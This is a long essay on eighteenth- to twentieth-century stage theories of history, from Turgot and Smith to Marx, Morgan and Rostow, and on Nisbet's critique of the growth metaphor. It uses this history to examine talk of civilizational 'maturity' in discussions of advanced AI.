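# Stage Theories of Civilizational Maturity and Their Use in Thinking about Advanced AI

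## What makes an account of history a stage theory

In a stage theory of history, societies, or humanity as a whole, pass through distinct phases in a fixed order, for reasons that hold generally. European writers produced many such theories from the middle of the eighteenth century onwards, usually with their own kind of society at the top. Anthropologists and historians have since largely given them up, but their vocabulary is still in use. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI is about to give humanity "almost unimaginable power", and expressed serious doubt about whether our social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it".

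Calling governments and companies "mature" may just mean that they are competent to do certain jobs, such as testing a dangerous system before its release or keeping an agreement with a rival. Nobody needs a view of history to judge that. But "mature" can also mean grown up, and someone who uses the word in this sense assumes much more, including that institutions develop toward maturity as living things do. People can easily switch between the two meanings without noticing.

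### Six claims

A full stage theory combines five claims:

- Subject: there is one thing that develops, and it stays the same thing throughout.
- Order: its phases are distinct and come in a fixed sequence, so that it cannot skip or swap them.
- Universality: the sequence holds for every case, including those that nobody had in mind when drawing it up.
- Inner cause: whatever moves the subject from one phase to the next lies within the subject.
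- Improvement: later phases are better, or more mature, than earlier ones.

Applying the theory to the present requires a sixth claim, that we can tell which phase we are in now.

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's account of history is one of the most complete examples of a stage theory. According to *Progress*, a survey article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hegel saw world history as the work of a single Spirit that realizes its freedom over four stages, following its own logic, and finally arrives in the Prussia of his day. The article says that theories of this type all treat progress as inevitable, global, and linear. They are teleological, meaning that they explain a process by the end towards which it is said to move.

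An account of history can make some of these claims without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Immanuel Kant as holding only that progress is possible. On this reading, Kant keeps a weaker form of the improvement claim, that improvement may happen if people reason well under good institutions. He also keeps an inner cause, in the human capacity for reason and in the tension between wanting company and wanting to dominate others. But his account has no fixed order of stages and no guarantee of reaching an end point. Other scholars read Kant as a teleologist, and some of his sentences about a "hidden plan of nature" support that reading.

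A similar separation appears within Marxism. In *Giddens's Critique of Marxism*, a review of a book by the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright agreed with Giddens in rejecting strong teleological theories of social evolution. But he thought Giddens was wrong to reject weaker evolutionary theories too, and argued that Giddens's own account of social change was one of them. Wright also treats sorting societies into types as distinct from explaining how a society moves from one type to another. Stage theorists tend to run these tasks together, but a good classification doesn't require a theory of how societies change.

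Some of the claims require more than they seem to, including the claim that there is a subject that develops. A frog clearly qualifies, because it is the same animal that was once a tadpole. French literature is a harder case, because no novel grows into another. ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, notes in its encyclopedia article on periodization that historians of literature or architecture build an unfolding development out of a discontinuous series of works and then divide it into phases. Humanity seems to fall somewhere between the frog and the novels. Its generations descend from one another and inherit knowledge, but it has no single body that acts or learns, and Amodei refers to "systems" in the plural.

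The choice of subject also affects universality. A theorist whose subject is societies can compare many of them to see whether they follow the same path. Humanity is a single case, so claiming that every case follows the same path adds nothing unless the theorist includes civilizations on other planets, which nobody has observed.

For a history to have ordered phases, each phase has to be more than a named stretch of time. ISKO summarizes a workable test from the philosopher James Griesemer, who studied how biologists divide up an organism's growth. A stretch counts as one stage when a single causal model explains what happens within it, and a new stage begins when the explanation has to switch to a different model. Few writers who divide human history into stages have tried to meet a standard like that.

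The claim about where a civilization currently is in the sequence of stages matters most in practice, and it may be the hardest to support. A doctor can recognize adolescence in a patient because doctors have seen many other people pass through it into adulthood.

### Neighbouring ideas

Several other ways of talking about the past look like stage theories and make fewer of the six claims.

A periodization divides the past into named periods for convenience, without claiming that their order was necessary. "The Tudor period," for example, groups Henry VIII with Shakespeare and the Armada so that historians can compare all that with what came before and after, but nobody supposes that countries in general pass through a Tudor phase. ISKO describes a long-running question about whether periods are real structures that historians discover or tools that they invent. Writers who took their periods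 from biblical prophecy could believe that the periods were real, while arguments that they are invented came with the rise of history as a discipline with shared methods. Periods tend to become hard to change because university departments, school curricula and museums organize themselves around them. They also tend to fit poorly when applied to other peoples. The geographer David Wishart objected to histories of the Plains Indians that took their periods from the history of the United States instead of from the history of the Plains Indians themselves. In such cases, people have begun to treat a convenient division as universal without anyone having argued that it is.

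A trend is a change in one direction, and it need not have phases. One example from the same essay by Amodei is the "scaling laws", the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. Amodei says explicitly that this curve might not continue. If it flattened next year, forecasts that had extended it would be wrong, but nobody would say that AI had been stunted.

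Cycles do have phases in a regular order. In the business cycle a slump follows a boom and a recovery follows the slump. What is missing is improvement, since the fourth boom need not be any more mature than the first. (A theorist can add a slow climb across the turns of the wheel, and some have, but the climb is then an extra claim with its own burden of proof.)

A measuring scale assigns each case a value. The World Bank, for example, sorts economies into four groups by income per head, from low to high. A country that grows steadily from the bottom group to the top will pass through the middle two simply because anything that rises continuously from one to ten passes five. This sequence can be mistaken for a law of development. A country can also fall back into a lower group later.

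Stage language can also be bare metaphor. A journalist who wrote in 1995 that the web was in its infancy meant that it was new and would change a lot, and a plain paraphrase loses nothing. We can tell whether a phrase is a bare metaphor by what the speaker infers from it. Someone who calls our time an adolescence and concludes only that power has outrun judgement could have said so directly. But if they conclude that adulthood comes next, they are making a claim about the order of stages, and they need evidence for that order.

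### Two hard cases

Archaeologists mostly use "Stone Age, Bronze Age, Iron Age" as a periodization rather than a stage theory. They sort finds by the material of tools and let the dates vary by place. Popular Archaeology's *Tracking the footsteps of West Africa’s prehistoric metalworkers* dates the Iron Age in Europe from roughly 800 BCE to the end of the first century CE, while the earliest evidence of iron production, from Anatolia and the Caucasus, probably belongs to the second millennium BCE. ISKO reports that one thesaurus museums use for cataloguing lists the Iron Age without dates. *A Deep Gazetteer of Time Periods* explains that PeriodO, a database of periods that scholars have proposed in print, contains hundreds of different Bronze Ages.

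The three ages can be read as a stage theory even if societies reached them at different dates. Unilinear evolution, the view that all societies climb the same sequence of stages at different speeds, predicts such differences. Skipped stages, however, contradict it. Across much of Africa south of the Sahara, metalworking began with iron, or with iron and copper together, and people went from stone tools to iron ones with no Bronze Age between. *Climatic and cultural changes in the west Congo Basin forests* analyses 586 radiocarbon dates from 328 archaeological sites in Atlantic Central Africa. The Late Stone Age accounts for 33 of the dates, the Neolithic for 97 and the Iron Age for 456. These counts are a poor guide to where people lived, since many sites were found only where erosion or road building exposed them. But the sequence has no bronze phase, and one well-attested skipped stage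 is enough to refute the claim that every society goes through all three.

The African evidence also bears on inner cause. Ironworking spread to Europe from Anatolia and the Caucasus, so Europeans entered their Iron Age at least partly by learning from neighbours. Whether Africans invented ironworking independently is still an open question, according to Popular Archaeology. A society that invented the technique and one that borrowed it could therefore show the same sequence of materials, and the sequence alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

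Reaching a phase also doesn't seem to create much pressure to leave it. *Evolution of an Early and Long-Lasting Iron Smelting Technique* (Morel, Lamotte and colleagues, 2026) studies a workshop in eastern Senegal where smelters worked for nearly eight centuries, from the fourth century BCE to the fourth century CE. They left 35 furnace bases and about a hundred tons of slag, and made only minor adjustments to their method in that time. This is one site, and other African ironworkers changed their techniques more, but it is hard to describe those eight centuries as growth towards anything.

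A defender of the three ages can adopt a coarser sequence, in which stone comes first and metal later. This sequence is consistent with the African evidence, but it is much less informative.

The other hard case is the claim that farming must precede cities. It has explanatory force because people who live packed together and work as potters or clerks need others to grow more food than they eat themselves, and farming is the usual way to get such a surplus. This reason for the order holds fairly generally, but it is not obvious whether that makes the claim a stage theory.

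The claim that there are no cities without earlier farming only identifies a prerequisite, so it is weaker than a stage theory. It does not imply that farming leads to cities, and plenty of farming peoples never built any. It also does not imply that cities are an improvement on villages, or that the same society must both farm and build cities. Venice grew up in a lagoon on salt, fish and trade, and bought grain that other people had grown on the mainland and overseas. Farming had to come first somewhere, but the Venetians did not have to go through a farming phase themselves.

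Prerequisites also don't form a single sequence. Cities may need farming, and wheeled transport needs the wheel, but the Incas built cities and a large empire without wheeled transport. Together, many such dependencies form a branching web with many routes through it.

Some apparent prerequisites are prerequisites only by definition. Critics of Jean Piaget's stages of children's thinking pointed out that a later ability often consists of an earlier one plus something extra, so the earlier one could hardly fail to appear first. They called this a measurement sequence. Similarly, if "city" means a settlement that lives off a farming surplus, farming precedes cities by definition. If it means a large, dense settlement, a big enough town fed entirely by fishing would refute the claim that farming must come first.

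### Two kinds of maturity

Civilizational maturity is the supposed fitness of a society or species to handle its own power. It differs from technological maturity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for capabilities close to the maximum feasible level of productivity and control over nature. A world could have either without the other. A civilization that could build nearly anything physics allows, but whose rulers used all of it to fight one another, would have technological maturity and almost no civilizational maturity. Valley communities with only ploughs and canals would be nowhere near the limits of technology, but they would handle what power they have very well if they shared their water fairly, settled their quarrels and did not exhaust the soil.

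One might object that the valley faces an easy test, since ploughs can do only limited harm. The objection exposes an ambiguity in civilizational maturity, which could mean fitness for the power a society has now or for whatever power it may come to have. In the first sense, a society can lose its maturity overnight without changing at all, because somebody invents a new weapon. That is odd if maturity is the product of growing up. In the second sense, the society would have to be ready for inventions nobody has yet thought of, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

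Writers who apply stage language to the future often use the term "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A war that killed half of all people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors fully recovered. A worldwide tyranny that could never end might be one, even if nobody died in setting it up.

Macrostrategy is the study of which present actions most affect humanity's long-run future. A macrostrategist might compare slowing a dangerous technology with strengthening the institutions that will have to govern it. The sensible choice may depend on whether the present danger is temporary, so beliefs about which stage humanity is in matter a great deal.

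We can judge a use of stage language by asking which of the six claims it depends on and what supports those claims. Amodei's question about maturity requires only institutions whose conduct can be fit or unfit for a given power, and some standard of fitness. It does not require history to follow a particular order. In the preceding sentence, however, Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Taken literally, that puts humanity at a known point in a sequence it could not have avoided, which requires both the order claim and the position claim.

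## The main stage theories of society, 1750 to 1960

European and American stage theories from 1750 to 1960 differ most over what moves a society from one stage to the next. Some writers thought it was the growth of knowledge. Others thought it was the way people got their food, conflicts over property, a series of inventions or a rise in investment. The cause a writer chose also affects which of the six claims he can make, since a cause that operates in one place may be missing in another.

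### Knowledge

In December 1750 Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, a 23-year-old theology student who later became the French finance minister, gave a lecture at the Sorbonne in Paris called *On the Successive Advances of the Human Mind*. He built a theory of history on the idea that people can pass on what they have learned, while each generation of oaks lives much as the last one did. Language and writing, he argued, let each generation inherit and enlarge a "common treasure" of knowledge.

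The stages themselves appear in Turgot's *Notes on Universal History*, which date from about the same time. Hunters need so much land that they live in small bands far apart. Where people could tame the local animals, they took up herding, which fed them more reliably and gave them property that others could steal. Herders who reached fertile country became farmers. A farm feeds more people than it takes to work it, so the rest could build towns, trade and study.

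In 1748 Montesquieu sorted peoples into hunters, herders and cultivators. In *Turgot and the Contexts of Progress*, the sociologist Robert Nisbet (1975) points out that Montesquieu used the list to illustrate the influence of climate and terrain, and that Turgot turned it into a sequence in time. Turgot argued that human needs are the same everywhere and lead people to develop the same arts, so that only circumstances make some peoples progress more slowly than others. He concluded that living peoples together show us "the history of all the ages". Nisbet credits him with founding the comparative method, the nineteenth-century practice of ranking living peoples as examples of humanity's earlier stages. Most of Turgot's evidence for the early stages came from this method, since he had travellers' reports of living hunters and almost nothing on extinct ones.

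Turgot made all six claims, but conceded that herding arose only where there were suitable animals. Two years earlier he had been much less sure. In a 1748 paper that Nisbet describes, he asked why great achievements are so rare and answered that chance played a large part. He noted that people took two thousand years to get from striking medals to printing letters on paper. Nisbet guesses that by 1750 progress had replaced Providence in Turgot's mind, as he was losing his Christian faith.

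The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician who wrote Turgot's biography, extended the theory into the future. Condorcet, in *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, divided history into ten epochs. He wrote the book while hiding from the revolutionary government, and it came out in 1795, the year after his death. People live in hordes in the first epoch, herd animals in the second and farm in the third, which ends with alphabetical writing. The next six follow learning in the West:

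- Greece, up to about the time of Alexander the Great
- the ancient sciences, until their decline
- the dark centuries, up to the Crusades
- the revival of learning before printing
- the period from printing until science and philosophy threw off "the yoke of authority"
- the period from Descartes to the French Republic

Condorcet's tenth epoch is the future, in which he expected inequality between nations to disappear, inequality within them to shrink, and human faculties to improve.

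Condorcet acknowledged that he could only reason about the origin of language from what human minds are able to do. For the time between that and the Greek alphabet, he had reports of many peoples at different stages, but nobody had observed any one people through the whole period. So he combined the reports into "the supposed history of a single people". He thought philosophers could stop guessing only for the period after the alphabet.

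Six of the ten epochs cover the history of one region, and Condorcet did not expect anyone else to repeat them. He thought Asian and African peoples would advance faster than Europeans had, because they could adopt truths that Europeans had reached only after long error. His claim of universality therefore concerns where societies were heading more than how they would get there. He also knew that some peoples had remained hunters or herders from time immemorial, which he blamed on climate, habit, superstition and their attachment to independence, along with the greed and cruelty of the "polished nations" they had met. He had no doubt that humanity was approaching "one of the grand revolutions of the human race".

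Turgot had also noticed that people explain nature first as the work of gods, then through abstract "essences" and "powers", and finally through observation and mathematics. Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who gave sociology its name, presented much the same sequence as a law in 1822. He called the stages theological, metaphysical and positive, and divided the theological stage into fetishism (treating objects as living things), polytheism and monotheism.

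Comte argued that the theological stage had to come first because people need a theory to observe usefully, but need observations to form a sound theory. Stories about gods solved this problem because people could make them up without evidence and then had something to test against experience. Abstract powers later served as a transition from gods to laws of nature. Comte thought the simplest and most general sciences went through the stages first, astronomy long before biology, and that the science of society would come last.

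Comte's evidence was the history of the sciences, nearly all of it European. He made all six claims, but the position claim fits badly with the rest of his theory. He admitted that the stages can coexist in one society, and even in one mind. If a country's astronomy is positive while its politics is still metaphysical, it is unclear which stage the country is in.

### Food and property

Adam Smith gave his version in lectures on law at Glasgow in the 1760s, which survive in students' notes. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith and Stadial Theory* quotes his list of "four distinct states" of mankind: the ages of hunters, shepherds, agriculture and commerce.

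To explain the order, Smith asked his students to imagine ten or twelve people settling on an empty island. Population growth causes most of the changes that follow. The settlers first live by hunting. When there are too many of them for the game to feed, they tame animals, which Smith thought took less skill than growing crops. When their herds can no longer feed them, they take up farming. As people specialize in different crafts, they trade their surplus, at first with one another and later with other nations, which brings the age of commerce.

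Law changes from stage to stage because the things worth owning change. Among hunters, owning something means little more than holding it, and a hunter who stops chasing an escaped animal loses his claim to it. That rule would ruin a herder, whose cattle wander. So herders came to treat an animal as its owner's for as long as it habitually came back, and later for as long as anyone could tell whose it was. Land became private property later. At first a whole community farmed it together and shared the crop. Once people had settled in towns, they found it easier to divide the land once than to divide the harvest every year. Commerce then added more kinds of property, and more laws to cover them. Punishments did not grow steadily milder or harsher from one stage to the next. Smith said that North American hunters hardly bothered to punish theft, while the Tartars, who lived by their herds,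 punished it with immediate death.

Smith gives government the same origin. In another student's notes, online as AdamSmithWorks' *Part I*, he says that hunters have no government properly speaking, only meetings of the whole village. Herds made some people rich and others poor, and a man with 500 oxen needed protection to keep them from a man with none. Smith says the purpose of government is "to defend the rich from the poor".

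Smith drew on the Old Testament, Homer, Tacitus and travellers' reports. The peoples of North America troubled him because they grew maize but kept no herds, which would mean that they had farmed without first being shepherds. He replied that a few stalks of corn behind the huts were only a seasoning for meat and hardly counted as agriculture. Yet to illustrate hunters' ideas of property, he told a story about a Canadian woman who lost a string of shell money on her way to reap her corn.

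Smith held the claim about order more firmly than the other claims. He thought Tartary and Arabia were too dry and mountainous for their people to move on to settled farming and republican government. He also did not think the age of commerce was safe once a people had reached it. According to AdamSmithWorks' notes, he told his students that Athens could once send out 30,000 fighting men but only 10,000 after its crafts had improved, because a weaver's work stops when he goes to war. Rich citizens then hired others to fight for them, and the small republics fell.

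The Scottish judge Henry Home, Lord Kames, applied the four stages to legal history in the 1750s and later to much else. His *Sketches of the History of Man* (1774) covers subjects including property law, commerce, luxury and the treatment of women. He thought farming did more than herding to create law, because farmers depend on one another's work. He was also more open than Smith about where the theory did not apply. He wrote that the sequence held in the temperate parts of the Old World, but that America had no herding stage because the northern peoples were too few for hunger to force them to give up hunting.

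No one had records of how any European people had passed from hunting to herding. The philosopher Dugald Stewart called the method that filled this gap "conjectural history" in his memoir of Smith, which he read to the Royal Society of Edinburgh early in 1793, as Hirst (1904) notes in *Adam Smith*. Where documents are missing, the historian asks how people with ordinary human faculties would probably have acted in the circumstances, and so shows how an institution could have arisen from natural causes. Stewart valued the result even where it departed from the facts, since accidents can push any particular country off the simplest path. "The real progress is not always the most natural," he wrote. A conjectural history is therefore more like a model than a chronicle. It can explain why herding might lead to property law, but it gives much weaker grounds for saying that a particular people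 took that path or will take it.

### Two doubters

Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted much of the sequence but denied that it was an improvement. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), people begin as solitary wanderers and then settle in huts with their families. Later they take up metalworking and farming, divide the land, and submit to governments that mainly protect the rich. Rousseau thought people were happiest when they lived in huts, and that metalworking and farming civilized them but ruined the human race. He argued that each later step made people more dependent on one another's labour and more anxious for one another's approval.

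Rousseau drew on travellers' reports of the Caribs and other peoples, and he said openly that his account of the earliest human condition was hypothetical. He also rejected the claim that societies advance from an inner cause. He thought people had the capacity to improve themselves but might have stayed as they were for ever without outside accidents. He therefore put the stages in order without claiming that people were bound to pass through them or would be glad they had.

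Adam Ferguson, a professor at Edinburgh, described three stages in his *Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767): savage peoples with little property, barbarous ones with property but no settled laws about it, and polished nations. He objected to a different idea, held by many writers, that a nation owed its laws to a wise founder. He thought that people mostly deal with whatever inconvenience is in front of them, and that nations "stumble upon establishments" nobody designed. Since no one is aiming at the next stage, nothing guarantees it will be a good one.

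Ferguson gave two of the book's six parts to decline and corruption, with Rome as a leading example. He thought the specialization that made commercial nations rich also endangered them. Workers who repeat one operation all day, and citizens who leave war and politics to professionals, may lose the ability to defend their freedom. Ferguson kept a rough order of stages and explained it by causes within society, but he thought improvement depended on whether citizens stayed active in public life.

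### Conflict

Hegel's four stages are the Oriental, Greek, Roman and German worlds. He summed them up by saying that the East knew that one person is free, the Greeks and Romans that some are, and the Germanic peoples that all are. In his account, history advances through conflict between what Spirit, his name for the mind at work in history, really is and the institutions that only partly express it. Wars and private ambitions bring about the changes without anyone intending them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this seems to make human tragedies inevitable steps towards freedom. Hegel's evidence was the recorded history of states, which he interpreted using a philosophy he already held. He thought Spirit moves from one people to another, so no single society has to go through all four stages, and China had made its contribution long ago.

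Karl Marx kept the idea that conflict drives history and looked for that conflict in production. A society has productive forces, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as its material and technological resources, and relations of production, the formal and informal rules about property. The rules help the forces grow for a time but later hold them back. For example, a rule that lets a lord forbid his peasants to leave the estate suits an economy of ploughs and manors, but a factory owner needs workers who can move to town for wages. As the forces grow, the classes that gain from the old rules fight those that would gain from new ones, until a revolution changes the rules and, in time, the law, politics and ideas that rest on them.

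In an 1859 preface, Marx listed the Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois modes of production as successive epochs, and he expected communism to follow. A mode of production is a level of productive forces together with the property relations under which people use them. His best evidence was for the change from feudalism to capitalism in England, which he documented with laws, economic writings and factory inspectors' reports. He had far less evidence for the earlier transitions and none for the transition to communism, which had not yet happened.

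The 1859 preface makes all six claims, or nearly does. Marx later weakened one of them. In a letter of 1877 he denied that his account of capitalism's rise in Western Europe was a theory of the path every people must take. In 1881, while drafting a reply to the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich, he thought that Russia's village communes might lead to communism without a capitalist stage, partly because Russia could borrow machinery that capitalist countries had already developed. Many of his followers treated the sequence as far more rigid than he did by then.

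### Inventions

The American lawyer and anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan proposed the most detailed sequence of stages. *Ancient Society* (1877) divides the human past into savagery, barbarism and civilization, and splits the first two into three grades each. An invention or a new source of food marks the start of nearly every grade.

| Grade | What marks its beginning |
|---|---|
| Lower savagery | The first human beings, living on fruits and nuts |
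| Middle savagery | Eating fish and using fire |
| Upper savagery | The bow and arrow |
| Lower barbarism | Pottery |
| Middle barbarism | Domestic animals in the Old World; irrigated maize and building in adobe brick and stone in the New |
| Upper barbarism | Smelting iron |
| Civilization | A phonetic alphabet and writing |

By these tests, most Polynesians belonged to middle savagery, despite their skill in crossing the Pacific, and the Aztecs, who had a great city but no iron, belonged to middle barbarism.

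Morgan argued that progress had sped up because new inventions enlarged the food supply and made further inventions easier. Supposing that humanity was 100,000 years old, he assigned 60,000 years to savagery, 35,000 to barbarism and 5,000 to civilization. He thought family, government and property grew alongside these inventions, from what he called a few germs of thought.

Morgan had more evidence than the Scots. He had studied the Iroquois first-hand and had collected kinship terms from all over the world, partly by sending out questionnaires. Among the Iroquois, a child also calls the father's brother "father". Morgan thought such terms survived from older forms of marriage in which groups of brothers had shared wives. The terms were real data, but he used them to infer the order in which forms of the family had developed, which he never observed.

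Morgan made the subject and universality claims as strongly as anyone on this list. He wrote that the human race was one in origin, experience and progress, and he protected the claim with his double entry for middle barbarism. America had few animals that people could herd, so he looked for an equivalent achievement there and kept the grade. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, built *The Origin of the Family, Private Property and the State* (1884) on Morgan's scheme.

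### Investment

In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the American economic historian Walt Rostow described five stages: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity and the age of high mass consumption. He meant his theory as a rival to Marx's and subtitled the book *A Non-Communist Manifesto*.

In take-off, the central step, a country raises its productive investment over two or three decades from about 5 per cent of national income or less to more than 10 per cent. One or more manufacturing industries grow fast and spur growth in others, as cotton did in Britain, and people who want a modern economy gain enough political power to keep growth going. After that, Rostow thought, growth becomes more or less normal. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802, that of the United States to 1843–1860 and Japan's to 1878–1900. Maturity came roughly sixty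 years after take-off began, and meant that a country could apply the most advanced technology of its day to most of what it produced.

These dates and investment rates made Rostow's theory easier to check than Morgan's or Hegel's, though the figures for early periods were rough. He applied the claims about order, universality and position to national economies, but loosened the claim about inner causes. He thought that outside Britain, the preconditions for take-off often came from contact with a more advanced country or intrusion by one.

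That exception mattered to policy because it meant the United States could supply the push from outside. A donor who believed in take-off could also expect to give a lot for a decade or two and then stop. In 1957 Rostow and the economist Max Millikan called for a large, long-term programme of American aid to poor countries. President Kennedy brought Rostow into the White House in 1961, and the administration's aid plans, including the Alliance for Progress in Latin America, adopted the goal of self-sustaining growth.

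Rostow's stages also gave him an account of communism, which he called a "disease of the transition". He thought countries between tradition and take-off were vulnerable to it, so they needed military protection as well as money. In 1961 he told American officers trained in fighting guerrillas that communists were scavengers of the modernization process. As Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser from 1966, he was among the firmest supporters of the war in Vietnam. His theory made it easier to describe a distant country's civil conflict as a temporary danger in a known course of development, but it did not imply support for the war. Someone could accept all five stages and still think that bombing would delay a take-off.

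### Whether people improved along with their tools

Most of these theorists ended the sequence with their own society or something close to it. Hegel ended with Prussia, Comte with the science he was founding, and Rostow with a way of life that most Americans already had. Turgot, Condorcet, Smith and Morgan all based their accounts of early stages on peoples living in their own time. They agreed much less about whether people become morally better as they become more capable.

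Condorcet was the most confident of the stage theorists that moral progress would accompany progress in knowledge. Most wrongdoing, he argued, comes from bad laws or from mistakes about one's own interest, and knowledge can correct both. He recognized that if farming and medicine kept improving, population might one day outgrow the food supply. He answered that people would by then have understood that they owe future generations happiness and not mere existence, and would have fewer children. This answer works only if people learn that duty before food runs short, and he gave no separate reason to expect that they would. The historian J. B. Bury, in *The Idea of Progress* (1920), thought that even endless growth in knowledge was a guess from a few centuries' experience, and that moral and social perfectibility "rests on much less impressive evidence".

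Turgot thought that ambition and war mixed peoples together and spread their ideas, so bad motives drove much early progress and gentler conduct came afterwards. He wrote that humanity would have stayed divided and mediocre if reason and justice had ruled from the start. Smith thought that commerce freed ordinary people from dependence on great lords. But he also warned in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations becomes dull and ignorant, and he wanted governments to pay for schooling to prevent this. Marx expected conduct to improve only after property relations changed, so a capitalist country could keep growing richer and more brutal at the same time.

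In Rostow's theory, maturity is purely technical. A society with a mature economy can spend its new capacity on power abroad, a welfare state or consumer goods, and reaching maturity does not determine which it chooses. Morgan believed in progress but came closest to saying that people's power had grown faster than their judgement. Near the end of *Ancient Society*, he wrote that property had become "an unmanageable power" and that the human mind "stands bewildered in the presence of its own creation". He expected human intelligence to master property eventually if progress continued.

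## Teleology and the comparison of history with growth

Many stage theorists described societies in the language of living things. Morgan derived institutions from a few germs of thought, and Marx wrote that the conditions for a new society mature "in the womb of the old society". Nisbet (1969), in *Social Change and History*, argued that such writers drew much of what they assumed about social change from this comparison with growth. He called the outlook developmentalism and traced it to the Greek idea of *physis*, usually translated as "nature", which he took to mean a thing's way of growing. Aristotle, for instance, held that families grow into villages and villages into the state.

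### Nisbet's argument

Nisbet starts by arguing that we are using a metaphor when we say a society grows, develops or decays. These words are literal for plants and animals, because we can watch a seed sprout, flower and die. Nobody has watched a civilization do this. We see people marry, trade, fight and govern, and some of their customs last while others change.

He had nothing against metaphors as such, and thought that even science needs them. The trouble starts when people draw literal conclusions from one. He found six such conclusions in the nineteenth-century theorists:

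- Change is natural to a society, so that a lack of change is what needs explaining.
- Change has a direction.
- It comes from within.
- It is continuous, with each step producing the next.
- It is necessary.
- The same causes drive it at all times.

All six are reasonable things to believe about an oak. An acorn needs rain, but rain doesn't determine whether it becomes an oak or a beech. Each of the six needs separate evidence when applied to a society.

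The metaphor also lets theorists set aside awkward cases. Comte compared exceptional events to the monstrosities biologists encounter, and thought a science of society could discard them. In 1845 John Henry Newman, who was about to leave the Church of England for Rome, drew up seven tests for telling the true development of Christian doctrine from its corruption, and he concluded that Roman Catholicism passed. A Protestant with the same facts but a different idea of healthy growth could have reached the opposite conclusion.

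Nisbet's next premise is that historians who follow a particular institution in a particular place mostly find it staying much the same. Large changes, he says, come in bursts and usually follow a war, a migration, a new trade route or some other intrusion. His example is the English language. It has internal processes of change, such as regular shifts in sounds, but nobody could work out how Anglo-Saxon became Chaucer's English by studying those alone. They would also have to know that the Normans conquered England in 1066.

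Nisbet argues that history looks continuous over the long view because users of the comparative method mistake a ranking of different peoples for a process. He found the sociologist Talcott Parsons still doing this in 1966. Parsons wrote that the marriage rules of Aboriginal Australians were unstable and had a potential for evolutionary advance. His example of a society that had moved beyond such rules was the Shilluk of the upper Nile. But Parsons was classifying two separate societies, neither of which had developed into the other.

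Nisbet conceded that a theory which began as a metaphor could still be true, but he thought it very unlikely. His objection is separate from Karl Popper's, which concerns whether anyone can predict the course of history.

### One change, explained twice

Around the end of the nineteenth century, the traditional Chinese family began to change quickly. The sociologist Marion Levy explained this largely as growth, with the main motive for change coming from the family's many internal strains. Sons obeyed their fathers well into adulthood, young wives served their mothers-in-law, and few households lived up to the ideal of harmony. In Levy's account, contact with the industrial West increased these strains.

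The same change also makes sense as a series of events. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–1842 and forced it to open ports to foreign trade. Factories, mission schools and railways followed, mostly near the coast at first. Young people who had depended on their fathers' land could now earn wages in a city. In 1905 the government abolished the civil service examinations, which had given families a strong reason to school their sons in the classics. The Qing dynasty fell in 1912, and within a few years students were attacking obedience to parents in print.

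Nisbet preferred the second explanation because, by his account, the strains had been there for two thousand years, and something constant can't explain why a change came when it did. This seems right about the timing, but we still need the strains to explain why the new opportunities led to change. Young wives and younger sons had the most to gain from leaving home, so the strains also help to explain who took those opportunities and what they did with them.

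Nisbet also exaggerated how little the Chinese family had changed. The historian Bettine Birge has shown that Chinese women lost much of their control over property in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. But she links the loss partly to the Mongol conquest, which supports his view of what causes families to change.

His general claim that societies stay fixed unless something disturbs them has less support than his criticism of the metaphor. In 1970 an ancient historian reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books and pointed out that the claim assumes that tensions within a society seldom lead to change. The reviewer could not check this for antiquity, where tensions usually leave evidence only if they produced a change. Nisbet himself remarks that people wrote events down because they broke with routine. He meant this as a point against continuity, but it also means that slow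 changes are likely to be missing from the record. (The reviewer had doubts about the Greek ancestry too, since Aristotle's account of how constitutions change includes interference by foreign powers.)

It is also hard to say what counts as an outside cause. Nisbet admired Max Weber's argument that capitalism owed a great deal to Puritan religious ideas, because Weber had found a cause outside the economy. But the Puritans lived in the same towns as the merchants, and often were the merchants, so their religion was still part of the same society.

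This matters most when the subject is humanity as a whole. Nisbet said that it was impossible to argue with the claim that civilization as a whole has developed through processes internal to itself. He conceded little by saying so, because the claim follows almost entirely from the choice of subject. The Opium War, for example, came from outside China but counts as internal when the subject is humanity. A cause that is internal in this sense need not resemble the one that turns an acorn into an oak, and it may be an accident. Some causes, such as changes in the climate, are external even to humanity as a whole.

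### Direction, cause and purpose

The claim that history is heading somewhere can mean any of three things, which need very different support. The number of independent political units in the world is a useful example. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that it fell from hundreds of thousands in 1000 BCE, most of them single villages, to fewer than two hundred by the 1970s.

In this case, the claim that history has had a direction is a claim about a count. The early figures are rough, but the fall is too large for any plausible error to account for it. Nisbet was sceptical even here. He thought that long-run directions tend to depend on the observer, and noted that Marx saw class struggle intensifying in the same Europe where Tocqueville saw classes disappearing. People do choose which trend to look at and how to measure it, but whether the number has then gone up or down doesn't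 depend on them.

Carneiro also attributed this direction to competition, in which larger political units conquered or absorbed smaller ones. We can test this explanation by looking at how particular villages and kingdoms lost their independence. A cause of this kind can also weaken or be outweighed by a stronger one. Since 1945 the number of independent states has more than doubled, mainly because European empires broke up.

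The claim that history's direction has a purpose is different in kind from claims about the direction itself or its causes. On this view, villages merged into kingdoms, and kingdoms into empires, so that there could one day be a world state. The rulers involved had purposes, such as land, tribute and safety, but those are ordinary causes, and hardly any of the rulers were trying to bring about a world state. Augustine could say that the purpose was God's, but that answer depends on whether his theology is true. Someone who offers no planner is using a state of affairs that doesn't yet exist to explain events that happened thousands of years ago. This is the objectionable kind of teleology, and claims about direction and cause don't depend on it.

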